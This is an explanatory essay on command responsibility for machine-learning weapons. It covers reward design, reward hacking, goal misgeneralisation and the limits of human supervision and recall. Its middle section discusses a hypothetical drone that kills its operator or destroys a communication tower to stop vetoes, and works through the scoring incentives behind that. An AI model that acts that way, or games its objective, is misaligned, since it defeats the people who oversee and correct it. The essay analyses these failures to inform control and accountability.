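# Command responsibility and the control of machine-learning weapons that pursue desired end states

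## What is a learning weapon that pursues an end state, and who answers for it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many weapons operate on their own after release, but they differ in how much a person has decided beforehand. A gun crew that fires a shell at a map coordinate has chosen where it will land, within a known scatter. A crew that fires a homing missile at a particular frigate has chosen the target, and the missile's guidance only has to get it there. A commander who releases a weapon to clear a valley of air defences has chosen an end state, but no particular launcher or radar to attack. Software determines which objects to attack, in what order, and when to stop.

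A weapon like that raises three questions that people often confuse: whether a commander can control it, whether anyone can know how reliably it will do its job, and whether someone justly bears responsibility if it goes wrong. The answers can differ. For example, a weapon may have an excellent record but no means of recall. A commander may also deserve punishment for what an uncontrollable weapon did, because the commander knew it was uncontrollable and released it anyway.

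### Autonomous, learning and frozen

The functional definition above concerns what a weapon does after activation, regardless of how it was built, so it covers some old and simple devices. A witness who offered a similar definition to a UK parliamentary committee accepted that it covers air-defence systems on warships and even a mine, as a very rudimentary case. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the American test too, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

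A learning weapon is an autonomous weapon whose behaviour comes at least partly from machine learning rather than from hand-written rules alone. To train software to recognise a missile launcher, for example, engineers run it on many images or simulated missions while a training procedure adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that turn an input into an output) until the results score well. The engineers may still be unable to state the rule that the software follows, even though they can read every parameter.

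Learning weapons in the field are usually frozen, meaning that their learned parameters stopped changing before they were fielded. A system with continual learning keeps updating its parameters from new data after fielding. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that most AI systems are static (frozen), and that even the drones that reportedly attacked without human direction in Ukraine in 2026 were not adapting to battlefield data.

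A frozen weapon that comes across a farm vehicle unlike anything in its training data will still classify it somehow, perhaps wrongly, but it is the same system that the testers examined. A weapon that keeps learning in use no longer is. Certification, as Areej points out, covers specified conditions at one point in time, and an enemy who uses camouflage or electronic deception can distort the data to which the weapon adapts. As a middle course, the makers can retrain the software between missions and issue a new version. This produces a series of frozen systems, with a chance to test each one before release.

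Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on how its owners choose to run it. Lord Hamilton of Epsom told the House of Lords that the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun can work manually, or can identify incoming targets and fire on them automatically (Hansard, 2024). The American company Anduril sells the Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself under a supervising operator. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. In an armed force, the person who decides how to run such a weapon has a superior.

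### Why commanders hand over an outcome

A chain of command is a line of authority that carries orders down and reports up. Each person in it has a superior who answers for what the people below do. In modern armies, superiors often let subordinates choose the means of carrying out an operation instead of prescribing every action. The commander issues a statement of intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and its end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over.

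The reason is that detailed orders go out of date. Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge at dawn and the defenders blow it up at midnight. A captain who knows only the order has nothing left to do, but one who also knows that the division must be across the river by noon will look for a ford. The captain is closer to the river than the general, can see more of it, and may have lost radio contact.

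An order like this relies on much that it doesn't state. The captain has trained in the same army as the general and knows without being told that shelling a crowded hospital to reach the ford is unacceptable. A captain in doubt can ask or refuse, and one who does wrong can face a court martial. A weapon over the valley has only its software, its data, whatever limits people set on it before release, and perhaps a radio link.

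*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that an autonomous cyber weapon can count as a subordinate, as a soldier does, even if it learns and adapts. Their reasoning is that soldiers make independent decisions but still count as subordinates because they act inside an organised system of people, equipment, procedures and legal authority that limits their independence, and that the weapon acts inside the same system. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that commanders control weapons through technical means, rather than the personal, physical and institutional means they use with soldiers.

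That is a significant concession, because technical means can control a weapon only in situations someone foresaw or while a communication link works. The paper's example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by reprogramming their controllers while feeding the staff false readings. The plant's network had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it once it was inside and had to exercise any control beforehand. A human captain who loses contact with his general can still be restrained by his conscience and concern for his career.

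### The British definition of 2017

The British Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual for commanders and planning staff, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under this definition, the system acts on that understanding and on what it perceives around it "to bring about a desired state". It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. By contrast, the manual describes an automated system as one that follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output.

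Learning weapons fit neither description well. Nobody wrote the rules that a trained network follows, so it is hardly "automated" in the manual's sense. But it can find and attack radars without understanding anyone's intent, so it is not "autonomous" either. The manual set the bar for autonomy so high that the ministry could state in it that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that such systems did not yet exist and might never exist. The functional definition, by contrast, already counts a Phalanx gun in its automatic mode as an autonomous weapon.

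The ministry's definition adds that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, although individual actions may not be. Commanders of soldiers accept the same uncertainty. A colonel may be confident that a patrol will secure a village without knowing which door it will knock on first. But this uncertainty complicates the question of who answers for a war crime, because a war crime is an individual action. A weapon could clear the valley on every flight and hit an ambulance on one flight in twenty, with nobody able to say beforehand which flight that would be. Its overall activity would still be predictable in the ministry's sense. The ministry's statement is also part of a definition rather than a finding, and only trials could show whether a particular learning weapon is predictable even overall.

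Britain does not currently use the 2017 wording as its official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee asked for working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, but in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024) the Ministry of Defence declined to adopt any "official or operative definition". The ministry said it was worried that people would treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it regarded as a threat to British defence interests. The government has also withdrawn the ministry's 2017 manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and the manual's web page names *UK Air Power* (JDP 0-30) as its successor. The withdrawal is weaker evidence, because the manual credited its definition to an earlier publication also numbered JDP 0-30.

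Two months later Lord Browne of Ladyton, a member of the committee, told the House that he understood the government to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous". According to Hansard, he complained that it left words such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable" undefined. By February 2026 the Ministry of Defence was using an even looser definition. Its call for evidence, *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), described autonomous systems as platforms or capabilities that can sense, decide and act with some degree of independence.

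So the ministry's later descriptions no longer require the machine to understand its commander. It is less clear that they have dropped the idea of giving it an outcome to pursue. The words Lord Browne picked out of NATO's definition include "desired" and "goals". The ministry's 2022 scale of autonomy, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), ends with a system that "makes independent decisions within human-defined goals". That description is close to the weapon over the valley, and it does not require the system to understand anything.

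Governments will have to return to these terms. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

### Four senses of "responsible"

"Responsible", like "autonomous", has several meanings, and a case from Just Security helps to separate them. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a specific formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, so the drones start to search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If one of the drones' attacks then violates the law of armed conflict, is the commander who approved the strike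 responsible?

The commander is responsible in the sense of being in charge. The commander held the post and approved the operation, and so has to report, explain and put things right, whether or not anyone was at fault. The British government mostly means this kind of responsibility when it promises that accountability can never pass to a machine. The Ministry of Defence describes a system that runs through the chain of command, the rules of engagement and "duty holding", in which named people answer for safety.

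Discipline is handled within the commander's own armed force. If standing orders required a fresh sighting before launch and the commander skipped it, superiors may reprimand the commander or take the command away, even if the drones hit nothing.

Moral blame depends on what the commander knew or should have known, and on what else the commander could have done. A commander who had a bad feeling about those twenty minutes and had time to check, but launched the swarm anyway, may deserve blame even if no regulation covers the decision and no court would punish it. If the manufacturer deceived the commander about the swarm's behaviour, the commander may deserve no blame.

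Criminal liability requires more, because a court must find every element of a crime that the law already defines. Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish two main routes to it. A commander who launches a weapon to kill civilians, or knowing that it will do so in the ordinary course of events, is directly liable as a perpetrator. But they argue that when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex and changing setting, nobody can say that the commander intended the crime or knew that it would occur. For such cases they turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that holds superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether that doctrine applies to the swarm's commander.

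These verdicts can all differ in a single case, and confusing them causes many misunderstandings. The cover note to the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) grounds British policy in meaningful human control "and therefore human responsibility and accountability". That inference is reasonable up to a point, but it makes responsibility depend on control, so a commander who turns out to have had little control could accept being in charge and still dispute the blame. The promise that a machine will never carry the responsibility also doesn't show that any person fairly does. Areej, in Homeland Security Newswire, lists the candidates: the commander, the operator, the developer, the model's engineers, and whichever authority approved the weapon for use. If each of them can fairly say the responsibility lies with another, and none deserves the blame,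 there is a responsibility gap, meaning a serious wrong for which nobody can fairly be held to answer.

The central dispute is whether learning weapons open such a gap. One side says that learning takes away the commander's knowledge of what the weapon will do, and control along with it. The other says that the commander keeps both by choosing when, where and within what limits to release a weapon whose behaviour other people have already studied.

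Much of Areej's case for the first side concerns weapons that keep learning after release, which are unusual. For a frozen weapon, which stops learning before release, the objection has to be that nobody can study a trained system well enough beforehand to know what it will do in a real valley. The second side also has a problem, because a commander who relies on other people's study of the weapon knows only the findings that someone passed on.

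## How does a commander's end state become a learned weapon's behaviour?

Whether people can study a trained weapon well enough before release depends on what training puts into it. Engineers have to turn the outcome commanders want into a number, and a training procedure then searches for behaviour that makes the number large.

Suppose the commander who wants the valley cleared needs friendly aircraft to fly through it for the next week without coming under fire. A computer can't score a mission directly against that end state, because the week isn't over when the mission ends. So the engineers choose proxies, things a computer can measure during or just after a mission, such as launchers destroyed, radars silenced, hours taken and civilian vehicles hit. They combine these into an objective function, the numerical score that training maximises. They may also add constraints, limits the system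 must keep to even when breaking them would raise its score.

Training on a very large number of simulated missions then produces a policy, a rule that turns sensor data into an action. Over the real valley, the policy works from pixels and radio signals. A learned component called a classifier has to use these to label objects as launchers, lorries or something else.

A weapon can satisfy a proxy without achieving the end state. Suppose the engineers count a radar as silenced when it stops transmitting. If the crew hears the weapon coming and switches the radar off, that counts as a success. It achieves the end state if the aircraft need only twenty minutes to pass, but not if they need a week, because the crew can switch the radar back on that evening.

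The score for a frozen weapon is also set before the commander gives the order. Someone decided how much a launcher, an hour and a lorry were each worth before the commander had heard of the valley where the weapon would be used. The commander can adjust only what the makers left adjustable.

### What training maximises

The military studies described here mostly use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by a score. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, explain why the US Army Research Laboratory took it up. People wrote the rules and constraints for earlier planning tools by hand, and rewriting them for each new weapon or tactic was slow and expensive. The laboratory wanted a system that would work out its own method from real or simulated experience.

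In its standard form, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the time step $t$ runs from 0 at release to $T$ at the end of the mission. At each step, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action the policy selects, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward, the points for taking that action in that situation. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. The sum is the total for one mission, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average of that total over all the missions in which the policy might be used, with their different enemies, weather and luck. Finally, $\max_{\pi}$ means that training searches for the policy with the highest average.

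The discount can make the weapon hurry when nobody ordered it to. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per hour, a launcher destroyed six hours into the mission is worth about 5.3 points instead of 10. The average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose hitting a school subtracts 100 points, each hour of delay subtracts 1 point, and one policy hits a school once in every thousand simulated missions. This lowers the policy's average score by a tenth of a point, the same loss as arriving six minutes late.

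Almost all of this learning has to happen in simulation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a report by the research organisation RAND, studied simplified missions against air defences much like the ones in the valley. They point out that air forces have flown very few real missions of this kind by the standards of machine learning, and that virtually all of them succeeded. So the real record contains hardly any failures to learn from. A simulator can generate millions of failures, but these depend on how its programmers imagined missions could fail. Zhang and colleagues also advise developers to balance the simulator's speed against its accuracy.

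### Launchers, hours and civilians

The weapon's behaviour depends heavily on the numbers in the score. Suppose the engineers award 10 points for each launcher destroyed, take off 1 point for each hour, and take off $p$ points for each civilian vehicle hit, with no discount for later points. The weapon can follow a patient plan, in which it waits for the traffic to clear, or a hasty one, in which it does not.

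| | Patient plan | Hasty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | 3 | 4 |
| Hours taken | 6 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles hit | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 24 | 39 − 2p |
| Score if p = 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Score if p = 8 | 24 | 23 |
| Score if p = 8 and the classifier expects 1 civilian hit | 24 | 31 |

With $p$ at 5, the hasty plan scores 29 and the patient plan 24, so the system chooses the hasty plan. The plans tie when 39 − 2$p$ = 24, at $p$ = 7.5, and the patient plan wins at any higher value. A penalty of 7.5 makes hitting a civilian vehicle exactly as bad as losing seven and a half hours, or three-quarters of a launcher. No commander's statement of intent contains such a ratio, but the system can't compute the score without one.

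A weapon that plans on board would do this calculation over the valley. One that runs a trained policy might not calculate anything, but training on the same score would have pushed the policy towards the same choice.

If $p$ is 8, the penalty should be enough to protect the civilians. But the system can only use its classifier's estimate of how many civilian vehicles the hasty plan will hit. If the classifier mistakes one of the two vehicles for a military lorry, the estimate is one civilian hit, the hasty plan scores 39 − 8 = 31, and the system chooses it. A higher penalty could make up for this undercount, since above $p$ = 15 even one expected hit would make the system reject the hasty plan. But if the classifier identifies neither vehicle as civilian, the hasty plan scores 39 whatever the value of $p$.

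The penalty could be replaced with a hard rule never to carry out an attack that is expected to hit a civilian, but the rule would cover only what the classifier labels as civilian. Suppose the classifier recognises one of the two civilian vehicles, which is parked beside the fourth launcher. The system drops the attack on that launcher and carries out the other three within the hour. The amended plan obeys the rule and scores 30 − 1 = 29, which is still higher than the patient plan's score, but it hits the second civilian vehicle because the classifier did not label it as civilian.

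The rule is still worth having, because it protects everyone the sensors recognise as a civilian, however many launchers an attack would destroy. But it depends on the classifier's accuracy. Engineers could forbid an attack whenever the chance of a civilian being present is above, say, 1 per cent, but that estimate also comes from the classifier.

*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) describes an experiment with the same dependence built in. Maathuis trained software to apply the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Each of the 54 possible cases combined four facts: civilian injury, civilian deaths and military advantage, each rated low, medium or high, and whether civilian objects were damaged. The software earned 10 points for giving the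 same verdict as a set of expert rules and lost 10 for a different one. After 1,000 rounds of training, its verdicts matched the rules in all 54 cases, with 34 proportionate and 20 disproportionate. When Maathuis counted psychological harm as an injury, the split became 32 and 22, and the software again learned every verdict.

The perfect score shows that a reward can teach software a rule that people have already written out in full. But the software was tested on the same 54 cases it had practised on, and it was given the levels of harm and advantage as inputs. Over the valley, a person or a machine has to work out from a blurred image that the expected deaths are "medium", and the experiment did not test that step.

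### Orders that armies have turned into rewards

*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes this translation for a kind of order that commanders actually give. The US Army Research Laboratory was building a planning aid for commanders, so its software controlled simulated units and no real weapons. The scenario was a five-hour brigade operation to cross a dry river bed, destroy the enemy and seize marked objectives so that a following division could continue east.

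The reward gave points for destroying enemy equipment, took points away for losing friendly equipment, and penalised units for being far from their assigned objectives. Park and colleagues included the objectives partly to speed up learning by building in the order's intent. They also blocked some actions outright, such as firing before a unit had detected its target well enough.

The whole operation was meant to open the road for the division following behind, but this reward includes neither that division nor civilians. The designers assumed that destroying the enemy and seizing the objectives would open the road, which is reasonable in a simulator where nothing else could block it.

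Training ran for two weeks on a supercomputer and covered about a million battles. At first, units moved at random. After about 30,000 battles the software had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, and after 420,000 it was calling in artillery. By 950,000 it had found a northern route that avoided detection and led to the enemy's guns. The human planners had not used this route in their version of the operation. Over ten evaluation runs, the enemy lost all its forces while most of the attacking side stayed fully capable.

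Narayanan and colleagues report that an earlier version of the project, built on the computer game StarCraft II, earned slightly more total reward than a human baseline and lost fewer of its own troops. The lower casualties are more persuasive than the reward score, which favours software trained to maximise it.

Park and colleagues also report that the structure of the reward strongly affected behaviour. A reward for destroying the enemy combined with a penalty for one's own losses can teach software to avoid fighting. If losing a tank subtracts as many points as destroying one adds, and the software is more likely to lose a given fight than win it, it scores more by staying away. A commander who ordered an attack would call that a failure, even though the software did what the engineers' reward favoured.

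Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view two years earlier. Their software learned to combine strike aircraft with jammers and decoys against a missile site, but they warn that reward functions can change behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly. They ask designers to take care that the reward captures both risk and intent.

If one fixed reward can't suit every operation, a commander could choose from several. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2023), a joint study by the German Army and Airbus, describes software that commands up to ten companies in a simulated battalion attack. The operator gives it a priority in words, such as attacking as quickly as possible or taking as few losses as possible. The researchers wrote a separate reward for each priority and trained the software on random mixtures of them, for a billion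 simulated steps over seven days. The resulting single policy attacked quickly when told to hurry and held back when told to limit losses. Holding back was also the better way to win in most cases.

In effect, this lets the commander set the exchange rate. The operator can change it in mid-operation, for example from moving unseen to destroying the enemy after contact. In the experiment by Möbius and colleagues, the words "as few own losses as possible" came to produce cautious behaviour because a reward for caution accompanied them in training. A phrase with no reward attached would have had no such effect. This is a more modest result than their claim that the worded command allows the software "to fully comprehend the intent of the operator's instructions". The researchers also say that the ability to follow human priorities can't be added afterwards without changing the model. The software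 issued its own orders in a vocabulary of about twenty words and symbols, and hand-written scripts carried them out.

### Five ways for the behaviour to go wrong

When a weapon does something its commander would have forbidden, the cause can be the objective, what the policy learned from it, the surroundings, other units, or changes since the weapon was fielded. The cause matters because different people could have prevented each one.

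A badly specified objective awards points for conduct that the commander would reject. The hasty plan at $p$ = 5 is an example. The sensors recognised both civilian vehicles and the software added up the points correctly, so nothing malfunctioned. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system reaches a high score by a route that its designers didn't foresee and wouldn't accept. A weapon that earns points for each radar silenced might learn to fly in and out of range, collecting points each time the same crew switches its radar off. Möbius and colleagues describe a simpler danger, that software rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect its own casualties and the mission's other objectives. The remedy is a better score, but someone has to notice that the existing one is bad. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a later RAND report by Scholl, Briggs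 and colleagues, warns that people who don't know the field may fail to recognise undesirable behaviour, and so be unable to write a suitable reward.

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its training score is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If every launcher in the simulator stands next to a generator lorry, a policy that attacks launchers and a policy that attacks whatever stands beside a generator lorry both get full marks, so training doesn't favour either one. If a field hospital in the real valley also has a generator lorry, a weapon that learned the second policy would fly there competently and destroy the hospital. Changing the score wouldn't help, because it was already correct. The engineers could have caught the error by separating launchers from generator lorries in some of the training missions, but only if someone had realised that the lorries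 might matter.

A weapon that has learned the right goal can still fail to achieve it when conditions differ from its training, for example when smoke hides the launcher or rain makes a road impassable. Park and colleagues expect this problem with their own system, which they trained without changes of terrain or equipment. They write that in a real operation the estimates of enemy strength will be imperfect, weather will change the ground, and reports from friendly units will depend on the radio. Zhang and colleagues think that trained software should cope fairly easily with changes in the number and position of forces. An enemy who disguises launchers as farm vehicles presents a harder test than one who moves them. This is also the failure that commanders have the best chance of preventing, because they choose where and when to use the weapon, provided somebody has told them what its training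 covered.

With many units, problems can arise from how they respond to one another. Möbius and colleagues demonstrated software that lets an operator detach one drone from a group and fly it separately, while the rest reorganise to continue the mission as best they can. This is useful when the operator needs a drone elsewhere. But if the operator detached the drone because it was about to attack an ambulance, the software may count the ambulance as an unassigned target and send another drone, unless it also receives the reason. The enemy also reacts. When Park and colleagues let both sides in their simulation learn, each side's policy kept shifting in response to the other's, which made the results hard to analyse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) still treats robust and scalable collaboration between aircraft as a goal.

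A weapon that keeps learning in the field can reinforce its own mistakes, which a weapon that stops learning before deployment can't do. It needs a score for each real mission, and its own sensors may be the only source of one. Suppose it destroys four vehicles in an hour and labels all of them launchers, although two were civilian. It gives the mission 39 points, and the update makes the same choice more likely next time. In a simulator, where the identity of each vehicle is recorded, the civilian vehicles would have lowered the score. The philosopher Marcus Schulzke argues that a system's initial programming limits what it can later learn, but a weapon can become much more likely to hit lorries while staying within limits that permit it to attack vehicles.

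These failures can look alike from the outside. Slides from SERC (2025), an American university research centre that works on defence systems, describe software that was meant to kill an enemy and occupy a town in a simulation. In one result, the software moved smoothly and left the road to hide from the enemy, but never engaged it. The penalty for being shot may have outweighed the points for a kill, as in Park and colleagues' warning. The software may instead have learned that reaching the town was what mattered, or it may have needed longer training. An engineer can't tell which from the hiding alone, and will fix the wrong problem if they guess wrong.

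### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known military story about a badly specified objective describes an event that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The society's summary, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), originally presented it as a simulated test, in a passage that Gizmodo Australia quotes. In the story, a drone had to find and destroy missile sites, and a human gave final permission for each attack. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred option, and it killed the operator, who was getting in its way. When it would also lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to try to stop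 it.

News outlets around the world reported that this had happened in a simulator. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) records that Hamilton then told the society he "misspoke". The society's correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, calls the story a thought experiment from outside the military. It quotes Hamilton as saying "We've never run that experiment", and that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome is plausible. According to the correction, the Air Force has not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

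The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but it does contain an argument about incentives. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator will forbid attacks on four. A drone that obeys scores 60, and one that never receives the refusals scores 100. Killing the operator therefore raises the drone's score unless the penalty for it is at least 40 points. If the engineers set that penalty at 1,000, destroying the tower still gains 40. Adding a penalty for each trick that someone thinks of does not remove the incentive to block the refusals.

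A different scoring rule would remove this incentive. If the drone earns points only for attacks that the operator has expressly approved, it earns none when the operator is silent, and protecting the tower helps it score. It would still have an incentive to win approvals, perhaps by showing the operator the clearest-looking image of a doubtful site, but this rule is a much better starting point.

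The story also requires a simulator in which the drone can attack its operator, and enough training for it to discover by chance that doing so raises its reward. If the simulator contains no operator and no tower, the policy can't learn from experience that attacking them helps. Hamilton's "plausible" is fair for a carelessly built system that meets both conditions, but the episode doesn't show how often anyone would build one.

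### Spoken intent and drone fleets in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened a $100 million prize challenge for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led a partner organisation in the challenge, said in the announcement by DIU (2026) that people should command through plain language expressing "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

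That list closely matches what an objective function contains. In the valley, the effects are launchers destroyed, the constraint is the rule about civilians, the timing is the penalty for each hour taken, and the priorities are how much of one to trade for another. The German software responded to a few priorities that its makers had prepared, whereas an orchestrator would have to handle whatever a tired officer says aloud.

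Large language models make that more feasible than it was in 2023. OpenAI joined two of the competing companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. This limit is less reassuring the more the translation has to fill in. Turning "send two drones to the bridge" into coordinates takes little judgement, but turning "clear the valley by noon, but go easy near the village" into settings for a fleet requires deciding how wide "near" is and how many launchers going "easy" is worth. A language model that makes those decisions sets $p$, even if it has no control over the weapons.

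Google successfully applied to a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarms, apparently the same one, but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion essay published in Breaking Defense in May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that asking a human to approve the final strike comes too late, because by then algorithms have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. That criticism is sound, and it applies to the patient and hasty plans. An officer who sees only the request to fire on the fourth launcher never learns that a slower plan existed. Annett and Giordano propose to encode the commander's intent as constraints and weighting functions that act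 on every decision the software makes. But a weighting function does the same job as $p$, and somebody still has to choose its values. The essay offers no test results, and it defines one of its three main quantities as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the figure caption.

The orchestrator is further along than that. On 19 November 2026 the department announced that the programme had advanced, and described it as a way for one operator to direct a mixed fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Evaluators have put the entries through live tests, and the department will publish the results when the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The evaluators looked at whether the software reduced the operator's workload and could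 integrate many kinds of vehicle. Software could do well on both and still turn "near the village" into something the commander did not mean. Donovan's answer to that risk was that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. An operator can do that only while the fleet is still reporting back.

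## How much control remains once the weapon operates alone?

A commander has three chances to control a weapon like the one over the valley. Before release, the commander chooses the weapon, the place, the time and the settings. During the operation, someone may be able to watch the weapon and correct it. If things go badly, someone may be able to call it back or shut it down. Each chance depends to a different degree on time, communications and understanding.

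| | Before release | Supervision | Recall or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours or days, unless the operation is urgent | Longer than the weapon takes to find and attack a target | Enough for the order to arrive before the next shot |
| Communications | None after launch | Constant and two-way, usually with pictures | One short message at the right moment |
| Understanding | How the weapon behaves in places like this one | What it is about to do, and whether that is wrong | That something has gone wrong |

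Jamming, in which an enemy transmitter drowns out the weapon's radio link, prevents both supervision and recall. Designers can program the weapon to stop attacking whenever it loses the link, but then anyone with a strong enough jammer can stop its attacks. An armed force that expects jamming therefore has a reason to let the weapon keep attacking without it, but the enemy can then choose when to end supervision by jamming the link.

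Even with a perfect communications link, a weapon can fire before its operator has time to use a veto. Suppose the weapon fires ten seconds after it labels an object a launcher, but the operator needs forty seconds to examine the picture. Making the weapon wait forty seconds would restore the veto but let some launchers drive away. Supervising many weapons at once causes the same problem. If twelve drones each propose one attack every two minutes, a single operator has ten seconds to review each proposal.

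Shutdown is also less useful when stopping the weapon is dangerous. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) stipulates that shutting down a supervised weapon should leave its owners no worse off than if they had never switched it on. A drone searching for launchers can often meet that condition by flying home, but a gun defending a ship may not, because by the time the crew shuts it down they have lost the minutes they needed for any other defence.

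### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe human control of a weapon by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon can't attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, or off it, nobody can intervene after launch.

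In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the US Department of Defense should abandon these labels. He points out that whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just the adjustment of speed and distance. Similarly, an officer who orders a weapon to clear the valley of air defences is in the loop for the mission but out of the loop for the attack on the fourth launcher.

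The labels also set no minimum for what the person contributes, so an operator who presses a button every time a light comes on is still "in the loop". DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an American gun system that automatically detects, tracks and fires at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but usually has very little time to do so. A former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, and said it came close to the limit of human reactions.

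DiNapoli's third complaint is that the labels focus attention on the operator rather than the system's designers. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences.

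These are good reasons not to treat "a human in the loop" as a guarantee. DiNapoli's last complaint, that the labels put the machine at the centre when war is a human activity, is mostly about emphasis. The labels are still useful for showing whether an order to stop can reach the weapon in time. This can change during a flight, since a jammer can turn an on-the-loop weapon into an out-of-the-loop one.

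DiNapoli would replace the labels with a standard of "meaningful human control", established by various means from design to use. This has the advantage of counting the work people do before the weapon is released. But the phrase also needs a definition, and Hua (2020) notes in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that there is no agreed one. Some campaigners take it to require human control over every attack, a requirement that an out-of-the-loop weapon by definition can't meet.

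### How well people supervise

The best-known failures of supervision involved the American Patriot air-defence missile during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado returned no signal identifying it as friendly. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the system's classification. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system again mistook an aircraft for a missile.

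People were supervising the Patriot during both shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned in training to trust the software. DiNapoli cites a stronger reading, that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, effectively passed control from the operators to the machine. The shootdowns are consistent with automation bias but don't prove that it was the cause. A crew with one minute, a poor view of the airspace and a warning of an incoming missile might also have fired if the warning had come from a human colleague.

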